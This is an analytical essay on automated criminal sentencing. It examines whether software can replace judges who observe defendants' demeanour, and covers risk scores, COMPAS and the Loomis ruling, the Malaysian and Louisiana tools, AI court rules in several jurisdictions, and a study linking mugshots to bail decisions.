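# Sentencing by machine without a courtroom hearing: nonverbal cues, the defendant's state of mind and the limits of automated judgement

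## What happens at a sentencing hearing, and what could a machine take over?

At sentencing, a court decides the punishment for someone it has found guilty of a crime. In most countries a human judge does this, and in serious cases the defendant is normally in the room. *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019) traces the use of statistics in criminal justice to the 1930s, when American officials used them to decide which prisoners to release on parole. Software now scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and some programs suggest how the court should respond. Some people would go further and adopt automated sentencing, in which a program rather than a judge decides the penalty in each case.

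One complaint about sentencing by machine is that the program works from a file, without the defendant present. It therefore misses demeanour, which is how a person looks, sounds and behaves in court, as distinct from what they say. How much that matters depends on what a judge gains from meeting the defendant, and at what point in the process.

### From the plea to the sentence

The American federal courts are a convenient example because they set out their steps in unusual detail. About 97 percent of people convicted of a felony or serious misdemeanour in these courts plead guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025). This matters to the argument about demeanour because in nearly every case there is no trial at which the judge could watch the defendant for days. Donohue points out that the judge has sat through only a handful of hearings by the time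 of sentencing.

The conviction determines the legal range of sentences, which for federal bank robbery is up to 20 years in prison. Some offences also carry a minimum sentence, and almost a quarter of federal cases in fiscal year 2024 involved one. Legislatures keep changing these limits. In England and Wales, the *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) requires courts to suspend most prison terms of 12 months or less unless exceptional circumstances justify sending the offender to prison.

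A probation officer then interviews the defendant, makes separate inquiries and writes a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background and circumstances. Under the federal rule, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 32*, the report covers any criminal record, the defendant's finances, circumstances that affected the defendant's behaviour, the harm to any victim, and a calculation of the sentence that the official guidelines recommend. Both sides receive the report at least 35 days before sentencing and have 14 days to object to anything in it.

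The guideline calculation is arithmetic. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives the hypothetical example of a man who robs a bank with a toy gun. Robbery starts at 20 points. He gets 2 more because the victim was a bank, 3 for brandishing a "dangerous weapon" (a realistic toy counts) and 1 for the size of the loss. Recruiting a getaway driver adds 2, and the driver being a minor adds another 2. Pleading guilty promptly and admitting what he did takes off 3, which leaves 27. His criminal record puts him in the second-lowest of six categories. The judge looks up the points and the category in a table, which gives a recommended range of 78 to 97 months.

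The 3 points for "acceptance of responsibility" come closest to credit for remorse in this calculation. In the example, they depend on an early plea and an admission, both of which a clerk could check from the file.

At the hearing, the judge rules on any disputed facts that matter to the sentence, ordinarily by asking whether they are more likely true than not, and hears the lawyers' arguments. The Sentencing Council's *Sentencing hearings* describes the same stage in England and Wales. The prosecution outlines the facts and whatever makes the offence more or less serious, and the defence responds with mitigation, meaning the circumstances of the offence and the offender's background. For *Mitigation*, Jacobson and Hough watched judges pass sentence in the Crown Court and interviewed them. They found that personal factors could decide whether someone went to prison or received a community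 penalty.

In the federal system, a victim's statement of the crime's effects typically goes into the pre-sentence report, according to the National Crime Victim Law Institute's *Integrating Crime Victims Into the Sentencing Process* (2010), and victims may also speak in court. The defendant then has the chance to speak, which lawyers call allocution. Before imposing sentence, the court must address the defendant personally, even if the defence lawyer has already spoken, and let them offer anything that might reduce the penalty.

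Finally, the judge passes sentence and gives reasons, and the defendant may be able to appeal. The recommended range does not bind a federal judge, who must weigh statutory factors and choose a punishment "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the purposes of sentencing. In 2024, judges used those factors to depart from the result of the guidelines in 20,255 of 61,678 sentences, about a third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

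Much of what the judge learns therefore comes from written documents, which a program could in principle also receive. The documents don't include the live hearing, most importantly the few minutes when the defendant speaks.

### What a sentence is for

Judges have to serve several aims at once. *Provisions applying to sentencing courts generally* lists five for adults in England and Wales: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and making amends to the people harmed. The Australian state of Victoria adds denunciation, which the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes* describes as condemning the offence. Donohue says that these aims only occasionally support the same outcome, and that judges disagree about what that outcome is.

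A forecast of reoffending helps with some purposes of sentencing and is useless for others. It is most clearly relevant to protecting the public, since prison does this by preventing crimes the offender would otherwise commit. Rehabilitating or deterring this offender also concerns the future, but depends on how much prison or a treatment programme would change what the person does. We can't tell from a risk score of 40 percent whether a year inside would make the risk 30 or 50. Deterring other people depends on how they react, which a forecast about this offender doesn't measure. Desert, the idea that the punishment should fit the wrong, concerns what the offender has already done, so a man who deserves three years deserves them whether or not he will ever do it again.

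A defendant's youth can be a reason for a longer sentence under one aim of sentencing and a shorter one under another, but a risk score reflects only the first. Young offenders reoffend more, so the score tends to be higher for a defendant of 19. Yet many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 45 who did the same thing.

Donohue worries that a precise-looking risk score will lead the judge to focus on incapacitation, keeping dangerous people off the streets, at the expense of everything else. The designers of these tools intended them for bail and parole decisions, not for setting punishments. Donohue cites a warning in an Indiana training manual that one widely used instrument "was never designed to assist in establishing a just penalty".

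### Why bail is an easier question

Much of the evidence on judges and algorithms comes from bail, the decision whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Nobody has proved the charge at that point, so punishment should not be a factor. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before the trial.

Bail is attractive to researchers because judges have fewer goals to weigh than at sentencing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on algorithms in criminal courts, discusses an influential bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). According to the review, the law allowed the judges in that study's data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A judge under that rule who jails people unlikely to flee or be rearrested appears to have made a mistake. A sentencing judge who imprisons a low-risk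 offender for a terrible crime may not have, because retribution and deterrence count too. Economists use the term "omitted payoff problem" for evaluating a judge on one goal when the judge is pursuing several.

Bail studies have their own limitation, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They are still a reasonable test of whether meeting defendants helps judges predict what they will do. They can't show whether it helps judges decide what someone deserves, so findings about bail should not be treated as findings about sentencing.

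### Score, recommendation, automated sentence

People who argue about "AI judges" often have different things in mind. The mildest is a risk score, where a program estimates, say, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the judge decides how to use the estimate. An algorithmic recommendation proposes a decision, such as an alternative to prison, which the judge may follow or reject. Rejecting it is called an override. Automated sentencing removes the judge from the individual case.

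Most, if not all, current systems are aids to human judges, according to Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement*. Buckland is a British politician who has also sat as a part-time Crown Court judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also assume that a human makes the final decision.

The complaint about demeanour is much stronger against automated sentencing than against risk scores. A judge who uses a risk score still meets the defendant and can consider whatever the score leaves out, although there is a danger that the judge will defer to the score and stop observing the defendant. Under automated sentencing, no judge is there to consider what the system leaves out.

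Sentencing rules can tightly control judges without a computer. From 1987 to 2005 the federal guidelines were mandatory. A judge still found the facts and faced the defendant, but had to sentence within the calculated range unless a narrow exception applied. Donohue treats this as a form of algorithmic control that judges and defendants disliked because it displaced the judge's discretion, which is much the same reason people dislike sentencing software.

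### How a risk score adds up

A risk assessment instrument uses recorded facts about a person to score how likely they are to reoffend or miss court. The invented example below scores the chance of reoffending within two years.

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 25 at the time of the offence | 2 |
| Two or more earlier convictions | 2 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 1 |
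| Current offence involved violence | 1 |

For example, a 22-year-old man with three earlier convictions who has never missed court and has just admitted stealing from his employer scores 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. If 15 percent of past offenders who scored 0 or 1 reoffended, 30 percent of those who scored 2 or 3, and 55 percent of those who scored 4 to 6, the program reports a 55 percent risk and labels him "high".

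To set the points, a designer collects the records of several thousand people, notes who reoffended, and uses a statistical method such as logistic regression to estimate how much each fact raises the odds of reoffending when the other facts stay the same. Rounding the estimates to whole numbers gives a table that anyone can use by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail instrument, appears to work this way with nine factors, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They also observe that most instruments in use rely on traditional statistics like these, though the term "AI" may suggest otherwise. Deciding where "high" risk begins is a choice about values, because someone has to judge whether jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing a dangerous one, and by how much.

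These scores are informative but far from perfect. The usual measure of their accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect instrument 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2022 review of nine sentencing instruments by Seena Fazel and colleagues, in which the larger studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. That leaves a lot unexplained, but a judge wouldn't necessarily see what the scores miss, since some of it may be luck that no one could foresee.

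Under the invented table, two 22-year-old men with identical records both score 4, even though one weeps through his apology and the other smirks.

### Signal or noise?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a compact way to describe the difference between the program and the judge. Let Y be what actually happens later, such as a new arrest. Then:

- the machine's prediction of Y is f(X)
- the judge's prediction of Y is g(X, U, ε)

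X is the recorded information that the program receives (age, charge and criminal record). U is relevant information that the judge can learn but that is missing from the data. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for noise, meaning influences on the judge that are irrelevant to the case, such as tiredness. The letters f and g stand for how the program and the judge, respectively, turn information into a forecast. A program applies the same f to everyone, while a judge's g may vary from case to case.

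U should therefore improve the judge's forecast and ε should make it worse, but the algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger.

People who object to sentencing without a meeting argue that demeanour belongs in U. Chief Justice John Roberts made this case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. He wrote that judges measure the sincerity of a defendant's allocution, and that much can turn on "a shaking hand, a quivering voice" or a brief break in eye contact. He added that most people trust humans more than machines to read such signs. That may well be true, but people's trust in judges doesn't show that judges read these signs accurately.

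The main reply is that much of demeanour belongs in ε. A defendant's hand may shake from remorse, fear or illness, and a judge who thinks they can tell which may be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list "expressions of remorse" as an example of U and "demeanour" as an example of ε. That line is hard to draw, because a judge hears remorse in a defendant's voice and sees it on their face. Perhaps it is best to separate the words from the manner. A transcript preserves the words, so a program that reads text could receive them as part of X, which leaves the manner in dispute.

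Whether a shaking voice helps predict reoffending can be tested, at least in principle. Researchers could compare defendants who have the same record and say the same things, but only some of whose voices shake. The shaking carries information about risk only if the two groups go on to reoffend at different rates, however moving it is to hear. Even then, it helps only if the judge interprets it correctly, and a judge who mistakes nerves for guilt would be misled by it.

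What counts as noise depends on what the court is trying to decide. A trembling voice might be useless for predicting future crime and still be good evidence of remorse, which many judges think should reduce a sentence for its own sake. That version of the objection is harder to test, because no record shows who was truly sorry in the way that police records show who was arrested again. U can also shrink, since a video of the hearing would put the shaking hand in the program's data. Whether the program could interpret it depends on the limits of present machines, which could change.

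### Objections that survive a perfect forecast

Several objections to automated sentencing would remain even if the program predicted reoffending without error. Treating them as part of the argument about demeanour only causes confusion.

One argument for keeping the hearing is that defendants are entitled to it. Buckland argues that an automated court would deprive people of the ability, perhaps even the right, to be "heard and understood". Federal judges must address the defendant personally even when nothing the defendant could say would change the sentence, so a more accurate forecast would not satisfy someone who believes in that duty.

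Buckland also objects on grounds of accountability. He concedes that judges can be opaque, but they work in public and others can contest and review their decisions. Donohue considers the judge very nearly as much of a black box as the algorithm, because federal judges need not explain their reasoning in any depth and appeal courts defer to them. Donohue seems right that the objection is weaker than it first looks. It counts against secret or inscrutable software, but a published points table is easier to inspect than a judge's mind.

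In common-law countries, the law develops partly through judges' decisions in new cases, and Buckland fears that automated courts would stop it developing. Critics also say that legal qualification takes human judgement, because it means deciding which legal category, such as murder, fits a messy event.

The objection hardest to answer with better engineering is about who may punish. Donohue describes sentencing as a moment of moral judgement shared between the judge and the defendant standing before the bench. On that view, a sentence is something one person says to another about a wrong, so a program could not pass sentence in this sense even if it always arrived at the correct number of months.

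## Where do machines already take part in sentencing, and what does the law allow?

Courts and prison authorities in several countries already use software at some point between the guilty plea and release from prison. In most of these systems the defendant still appears before a judge, who can ignore the program's recommendation. The exceptions below are an English procedure for very minor offences and a Louisiana parole rule, and neither depends on advanced technology.

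| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Does the person get a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian sentencing tool | Facts about the offender and the offence | A suggested sentence | Magistrate or judge | Yes |
| Chinese sentencing assistance | Case documents and past judgments | Similar cases and a reference sentence | Judge | Yes |
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | The criminal file and an interview | Risk scores from 1 to 10 | Judge | Yes |
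| Online conviction in England and Wales | An online guilty plea | A conviction and a preset penalty | Nobody, in the individual case | Only if they choose court |
| Louisiana parole rule | Mostly facts from before prison | A low, moderate or high risk rating | The rating can refuse parole; only the board can grant it | In practice, only if rated low risk |

### Suggested sentences in Malaysia and China

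In February 2020 a 26-year-old unemployed man pleaded guilty to drug possession before a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah. A program's recommendation of nine months in jail appeared on a screen in the courtroom, and he received that sentence. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* described the day's proceedings as the first in the country to use AI.

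The judiciary had developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems. At first it covered only drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). In July 2021 the court authorities announced that they would gradually extend it to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. In that version, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and in drug cases the quantity. The program then recommends a sentencing range based on how the Sabah and Sarawak courts sentenced comparable cases.

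The Malaysian tool differs from a risk score in what it predicts. Its designers fitted it to judges' past decisions, whereas designers of risk assessment instruments fit them to what offenders did after release. The Malaysian tool can show a magistrate that ten months is the usual sentence for such a case, but not whether that sentence is a good one.

It also can't adjust for demeanour. Past magistrates may well have given lighter sentences to defendants who seemed sorry, and those sentences would be in the data, but none of the listed inputs records who seemed sorry. The suggestion is therefore roughly an average across defendants who seemed sorry and those who didn't, and the magistrate has to make any allowance for how a particular defendant comes across.

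Judges in Sabah and Sarawak were free to depart from the tool's recommendation and followed it in only a third of cases, according to an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, reported by Scroll. So they were not routinely accepting its recommendations, at least in the early period, when the tool was new and people were watching how courts used it.

The reported cases suggest that magistrates can depart from the tool's recommendation for reasons unrelated to meeting the defendant. In a 2020 case, the tool recommended 10 months for a man with 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, but the magistrate gave him 12 to send "a clear message to the offenders out there". The magistrate could have reached that view from the file alone. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation. In 2021 a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur fined a man 1,800 ringgit for causing hurt,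 where the tool had recommended 800 to 1,000.

In a third case, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice dates to 2025, a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine appealed against a 10-month sentence that matched the tool's suggestion. The High Court upheld the sentence, saying the magistrate had applied the right principles. The man had seven times as much of the drug as the defendant in the 2020 case, yet the tool suggested the same term for both. Their criminal records may explain that, but a defendant can't tell without seeing how the program weights each fact.

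Malaysian lawyers objected early on. Hamid Ismail, who defended a man sentenced with the tool's help, complained that nobody had properly consulted lawyers or the public and that the country's criminal procedure code makes no provision for AI. "I think it's unconstitutional," he said in Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*. Others worried about lost discretion and the narrow data set, which covered only five years of cases, from 2014 to 2019. The developer had removed race from the variables, but the later version includes nationality and occupation among its inputs, and either could partly stand in for race.

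As of July 2026, Malaysia still had no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford institute. The government was preparing a general AI bill, but its published plans didn't mention criminal procedure. Malaysia has told the United Nations that the tool is a "non-binding guideline for judges". This is official policy, but it isn't set out in any AI statute.

Chinese courts have built sentencing aids on a larger scale. The best known is Shanghai's "206 system", which the city's High People's Court began developing with the technology company iFlytek in 2017. It mainly checks whether the evidence in a criminal case meets set standards, but it also finds similar cases and suggests a reference sentence. Some courts elsewhere in China have software that compares a draft judgment with past ones and raises an alert if the outcome differs greatly from theirs.

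Such an alert can put more pressure on a judge than a suggestion does, particularly if it also reaches the judge's superiors. A judge who saw something in the defendant that justified leniency would then have to defend an unusually light sentence to people who never met the defendant. China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI must not replace judges, however far the technology advances, and that judges remain responsible for the decision. The same opinion allows courts to use AI output as a reference in supervising judges, so it doesn't remove the pressure.

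### Loomis and the conditions on risk scores

American courts use risk scores more often than suggested sentences. The leading ruling on whether they may use these scores is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

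Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that such scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to consecutive terms totalling six years in prison and five under supervision.

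The judge had met Loomis and did not believe him. He later said this was because Loomis's explanation was "inconsistent with the facts", so his stated reason concerned the evidence rather than Loomis's manner.

On appeal Loomis argued that the scores had denied him a fair process because the company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't test its accuracy, because the scores described groups of people rather than him, and because the formula took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the facts that went into the report, even if he couldn't see how the company weighted them, and that a score considered alongside other evidence gave the judge more information about him. It also held that including sex made the forecast more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

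The court was uneasy about the instrument, though. It repeated the state corrections department's example of a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision. That person will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with a score in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion.

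The court therefore attached conditions to the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings about the secret formula, the reliance on group data and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin. The warnings must also cover research suggesting that the scores may wrongly classify minority offenders as high risk, and the fact that COMPAS was designed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

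Judges may still use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is also the purpose of Virginia's instrument, or to help set the terms of supervision. They may also count a score as one factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

These rules are hard to apply together. The court lets judges use the score to decide whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not to decide whether to imprison them. But the usual alternative to supervision is prison, so the score can still affect who is imprisoned. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor whom ProPublica interviewed about the ruling, doubted that judges could keep to these limits, because a high score will make a minimum sentence less likely regardless of the warning.

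The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to meet. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted that the other factors supported it. They may have, but almost every defendant with a high score also has a criminal record, so a judge who relied heavily on the score could nearly always cite other reasons.

The ruling prevents Wisconsin courts from simply converting a COMPAS score into a sentence and requires the judge to give reasons. It binds only Wisconsin's courts. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

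### A conviction without a court in England and Wales

Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created the clearest example of automated sentencing in law, an "automatic online conviction option" for England and Wales that involves no forecast. Someone accused of a qualifying offence receives an electronic notice explaining that, if they intend to plead guilty, they may agree to a conviction and a preset penalty. If they accept online, both follow automatically.

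The scheme covers only certain summary offences, which are minor offences that magistrates try without a jury, and none that carry prison. The campaign group Fair Trials (2022) described it as working "without any court involvement". According to the Solicitors Journal's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, the scheme applies to adults and can impose the fine, penalty points, compensation, costs and surcharge electronically, but defendants can always insist on going to court.

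The same article refers to a punishment decided by a single magistrate, which seems inconsistent with a procedure that does not involve a court. That description better fits an older English procedure in which one magistrate decides minor cases from written documents. Under the automatic option, the penalty is fixed before anyone knows who the defendant will be.

A fixed penalty avoids much of the argument about demeanour. Everyone who commits the offence pays the same amount, so a tearful apology wouldn't change the result even if a magistrate were there to see it. The drawback is that a preset amount ignores what the offender can afford, which a court has to consider when it sets an ordinary fine.

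I worry more about the guilty plea than the penalty. Someone with a good defence might accept the offer just to get the matter over with, and no magistrate would be there to notice that their account didn't amount to an admission.

In *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022), the British legal reform charity JUSTICE described the procedure as part of a "radical change to the criminal justice system". Under the Act, the defendant can't appeal to the Crown Court against the conviction or the preset penalty, although a magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that appears unjust.

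Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* took effect on 7 November 2023, according to the Act's official text. The procedure is therefore lawful, but that doesn't show whether or how often prosecutors use it.

### A score that rules out parole in Louisiana

Louisiana's scheme has far higher stakes. Parole, which is early release from prison under supervision, comes after sentencing but determines how much of a sentence someone serves. The parole hearing also gives prisoners a chance to speak for themselves, much as allocution does.

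The state's risk assessment tool is TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told the American investigative newsroom ProPublica that the aim was to give the riskiest prisoners more counselling, therapy and job training. Its inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, but nothing about what the person has done in prison to change.

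From 2018, the parole board treated the score as one consideration among several. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) gave it much more weight. Previously, a low-risk rating was one of the conditions for parole by majority vote, and the board could still release other prisoners by unanimous vote. The new law requires both a unanimous vote and a low-risk rating.

As written, Louisiana law makes the rating a condition of granting parole, not of holding a hearing. Yet officials cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' scores. This is understandable because a hearing that can't lead to release has little point. But the law still requires the board to interview a prisoner before ordering parole, while a prisoner can be refused parole because of a score without a meeting.

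About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. One was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year drug sentence. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible.

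Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing took place in 2021. The prison warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and working as a truck driver. One success doesn't show that boards usually pick the right exceptions. A program could also have received the warden's account of Allen's conduct in prison in writing, so his case is a better argument against TIGER's choice of inputs than for the value of seeing his face.

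The score is only part of the reason parole has fallen sharply. ProPublica found that the board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. In his first two years, it held 714 hearings and released 185 people. At the old release rate of 48 percent, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. Fewer hearings therefore account for most of the drop. A harsher board or harder cases account for the rest.

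The score doesn't account for all of the missing hearings either. The same law requires three years without a serious disciplinary offence, up from one, and the board's director points out that earlier reforms had already freed many prisoners with easier cases.

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, said it would clear unrealistic applications so the board could concentrate on deserving prisoners. But the board's caseload had fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raised a constitutional problem. American law forbids increasing a punishment after the crime, and taking away a chance of parole that existed at sentencing may do that.

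The rule appears to remain in use. In May 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm. The rule should affect fewer people over time, however, because Louisiana has almost entirely abolished parole for crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024).

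### What the rules forbid

Some rules bar any use of AI in deciding a sentence. Others let a program propose the sentence as long as a judge makes the decision, though under the weakest of these rules the judge may do little more than sign the proposal.

The strictest rules come from India. In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court adopted a policy that bars courts from using AI for "bail/sentencing considerations", as quoted in LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. The ban applies even if a judge reviews the output, according to Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*. A Gujarat magistrate therefore could not even consult the Malaysian tool. The Kerala High Court's *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* likewise allows AI as support but never for judicial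 decisions.

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for the whole country's courts and tribunals on 3 June 2026. Regulation 20 would forbid using AI to reach judgments, decide sentences or determine whether witnesses are credible, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). But the draft also provides that no judicial outcome shall be reached "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". Read strictly, Regulation 20 would prevent AI from even suggesting a sentence to a judge, while the other wording would permit a suggestion if the judge made the final decision. The final text may settle this, but the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in late November 2026.

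Article 11 of the European Union's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit criminal justice decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, as a sentence does. However, EU or national law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A member state might therefore be able to introduce something like the English online procedure, provided that defendants could bring in a human.

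It is less clear how much a judge must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule in general data protection law and held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If courts applied the same reasoning to sentencing, a judge who routinely signed whatever the program suggested might not satisfy the directive. However, that case concerned lending, and the criminal rule has its own wording.

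The EU's AI Act instead classes AI as "high-risk" if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Software that recommends a sentence to a judge seems to fit this description. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that a person can oversee them and disregard their output. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision must remain "human-driven". Courts can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it doesn't by itself ban machines from replacing judges.

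These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The new start date for this category is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Gujarat and Kerala forbid automated sentencing, and India's national draft would too. Wisconsin forbids sentences based on COMPAS alone and requires judges to give reasons, while the EU directive forbids solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. China's opinion and Malaysia's official policy require only that a judge make the final decision. England has authorised automation for a narrow set of minor offences. Louisiana has gone further in one respect, because its parole board can't override a bad score even if every member wants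 to.

None of these rules on AI requires the judge to meet the defendant. A judge who decided a sentence from the file alone, without using AI, would comply even with Gujarat's ban. The defendant's right to appear and speak comes from other law, such as the American federal rule on allocution, so a country could abolish the hearing and still have human judges decide every sentence.

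## How much do faces, voices and manner affect a judge's decision?

Judges seldom mention a defendant's face when they explain a decision, so researchers have to infer its effect from the decisions themselves. The most detailed attempt concerns bail rather than sentencing. It measures how much a defendant's face influences the judge, not whether the judge learns anything true from it.

### Predicting bail decisions from a photograph

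Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), collected records of 81,166 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from January 2017 to January 2020. The sheriff's office posts a mugshot of each arrested person online, showing the head and shoulders from the front against a grey background. After dropping unusable cases, such as those without a photograph, the researchers had 51,751 arrests. Judges decided on bail within a day or two of each arrest, and about 23 percent of these defendants stayed in jail.

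They built two models to predict whether the judge would jail the defendant, not whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. One used the charge, criminal record, age and gender. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot.

Ludwig and Mullainathan measured accuracy as researchers do for risk scores, by how often a jailed defendant scored higher than a released one. Guessing would give 0.5. The mugshot model alone reached 0.625 and the two models together reached 0.780, so the mugshot's gain over guessing (0.125) was 45 percent of the combination's (0.280). R², the share of the variation in decisions that a model explains, was 0.03 for the mugshot and 0.11 for the combination, a ratio of about 27 percent. They therefore say that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in jailing.

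The 45 percent is a share of the predictable variation only. The mugshot explains about 3 percent of all the variation in who went to jail, and even the combined model left 89 percent unexplained. The unexplained part could come from things neither model received, such as the police account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments, from differences between judges, or from chance. Hiding the face would not remove the full 45 percent, because a photograph shows the defendant's sex and rough age, which the other model already had.

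The differences are still large in practical terms. The quarter of defendants with the highest mugshot scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, and the average jailing rate was 23 percent. The gap between men and women was 10.2 points, and between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes it was only 4.8. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the photograph's relative importance, because a score designed to predict jailing will separate people better than a single fact does, and "violent" covers offences of very different seriousness.

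Race explains little of this. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the faces for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists knew to affect how people treat each other: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, when both were of the same sex and race and about the same age. The guesses were right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. All these measures, together with age, sex and race, explained 22 percent of the variation in the mugshot scores, and sex alone accounted for most of that.

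The mugshot score also kept most of its power to predict what judges did when all of the controls were added. A defendant whose score was 10 points higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to stay in jail without any controls, and about 6 percentage points more likely with all of them. The main results held up in 19,009 cases that Ludwig and Mullainathan had set aside until a journal accepted the article.

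None of this proves that the face caused the decisions. That comparison controls for traits of the person in the photograph, but not for the charge or criminal record, so part of the link could arise because people with a certain look tend to face more serious cases. The data also count defendants as detained if they haven't paid cash bail within three days, so a face that shows poverty could predict jail without having affected the judge.

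### Finding out what the model had noticed

A neural network's score doesn't show which features of the face produced it, so Ludwig and Mullainathan made pairs of artificial faces and asked people to describe how each pair differed.

They first trained an image generator on the mugshots to produce realistic photographs of people who don't exist. They then changed one of these faces in small steps, each of which raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail while keeping the picture realistic. In one pair, the two versions of the same man had predicted chances of 13 and 41 percent. These pairs differ mostly in whatever the model responds to, whereas two real mugshots also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with bail.

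The researchers checked the method on age, which everyone can recognise. People picked the older face in 97.8 percent of pairs, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

They then showed 54 people pairs that differed in the predicted chance of jail, and told them after each guess whether it was correct. The participants began at little better than chance and reached 67 percent accuracy after 30 pairs. When asked what they had seen, nearly 40 percent said, in some form, that one man was better groomed. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mugshots for grooming, without knowing what the first group had said. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted chances of jail.

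To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new model on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone. This time, about 22 percent of the comments referred to a wide, full or heavy face. Defendants with heavier faces were more likely to be released. The link remained after the researchers accounted for people's ratings of how babyish the faces looked, so it isn't explained by the baby-faced appearance that earlier mock-trial research had suggested might help a defendant.

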